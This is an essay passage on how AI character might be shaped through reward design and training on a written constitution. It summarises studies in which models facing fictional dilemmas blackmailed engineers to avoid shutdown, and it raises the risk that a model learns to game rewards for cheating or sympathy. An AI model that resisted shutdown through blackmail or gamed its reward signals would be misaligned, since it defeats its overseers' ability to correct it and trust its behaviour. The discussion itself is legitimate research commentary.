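Leaving spite out of the reward function would therefore not keep it out of a language model. Developers would have to filter the training text or train the model to behave differently. Anthropic tries to do the latter with *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a written description of the character it wants. In it, Anthropic generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and asks for "genuine care and ethical motivation" combined with practical wisdom. People can read and debate this kind of target without first having to infer it from the brain.

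Some evidence suggests that the method works. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, followed up on earlier research in which AI models facing fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced such misbehaviour by more than two-thirds, although the training material was unrelated to the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on situations like those in the test, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in very different situations.

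*Anthropic Teaching Claude Why* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the better-behaved versions of a small model continued to behave better than the others during later reinforcement learning. That training used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the result doesn't show whether good character would last through long training on programming or other tasks that reward clever cheating.

Human innate rewards could matter much more if AI developers turn to brain-like designs. Byrnes expects them to, because he thinks language models will never match humans' ability to figure things out over long periods. Language models have disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, which makes a permanent limit less plausible. Byrnes replies that such results still rely on concepts that humans developed.

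Reward design may matter for language models too. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* argues that learning from text gives a model many possible ways to behave, and reinforcement learning selects among them. A reward modelled on human sympathy could help make that selection. Connecting this reward to the right concepts would be easier in a language model than in a newborn brain, because the model would already have learned about people and their feelings from text. But it would also have read about reward signals, so it might learn to score well on whatever measured its sympathy.
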